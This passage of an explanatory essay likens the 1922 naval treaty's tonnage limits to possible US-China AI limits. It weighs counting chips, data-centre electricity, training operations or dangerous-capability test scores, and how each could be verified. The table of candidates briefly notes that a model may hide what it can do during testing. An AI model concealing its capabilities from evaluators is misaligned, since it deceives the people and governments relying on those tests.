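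The choice of what to count would matter as much as the ratio, as it did when Hughes and the Japanese disagreed over whether to count unfinished ships. American negotiators would want to freeze computing power, while Chinese negotiators would prefer to freeze the abilities of AI systems.

### What could take the place of tonnage

A standard ton worked well as a unit because navies agreed on how to measure it and could see one another's largest ships. Nothing in AI is as convenient, but there are several candidates:

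| What to count | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Declarations, sales records and visits to data centres | Small groups of chips are easy to hide |
| Electricity for data centres | Satellite images and records of grid connections | The same power runs more computing on better chips |
| Operations used to train a model | Inspectors on site, or devices attached to the chips | Better methods achieve more with fewer operations |
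| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Joint tests before release | Testing can expose secrets, and a model may hide what it can do |

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the warships limited in 1922, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count them. Each battleship belonged to one country, but if a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country's data centre, a treaty would have to specify which country's total includes them. The same problem arises with the American controls of November.

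Electricity is easier to observe from outside, but an equal limit on it would favor the United States. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. If, hypothetically, they did half as much work for the same power, a limit of one gigawatt each would give the United States twice as much computing as China. The standard ton had a similar bias because it excluded the weight of fuel.

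A formula like the cruiser yardstick of 1929 could give an efficient chip more weight than an inefficient one. But chips change faster than cruisers did, so negotiators would have to revise the formula often.

Dodge and Hochberg's objection to counting is only partly right. Inspectors cannot tell from a building whether the model inside is writing a legal brief or a phishing email, but the naval treaty limited how many ships navies had without controlling how they used them. The more serious difficulty is that a cap on chips would also restrict medical research, software and much else, so both governments would give up income as well as arms. Battleships had no civilian use, so scrapping them saved money and cost the economy little.

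Verifying an agreement on AI would require more trust than verifying the 1922 treaty, which provided for no inspectors. A research group can estimate the size of a data centre from outside, but it cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To show which, a government would have to admit its rival's inspectors or put monitoring devices on the chips. Either measure would make companies worry about theft and armed forces worry about spying.

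Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to what the two governments already plan to discuss. Bessent wants to compare ways of testing models before release, and 玉渊谭天 wants a shared scale of risks. If the governments agreed on a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, each could apply it to its own companies' models. This would give them a common unit of measurement before either had to accept a ratio.
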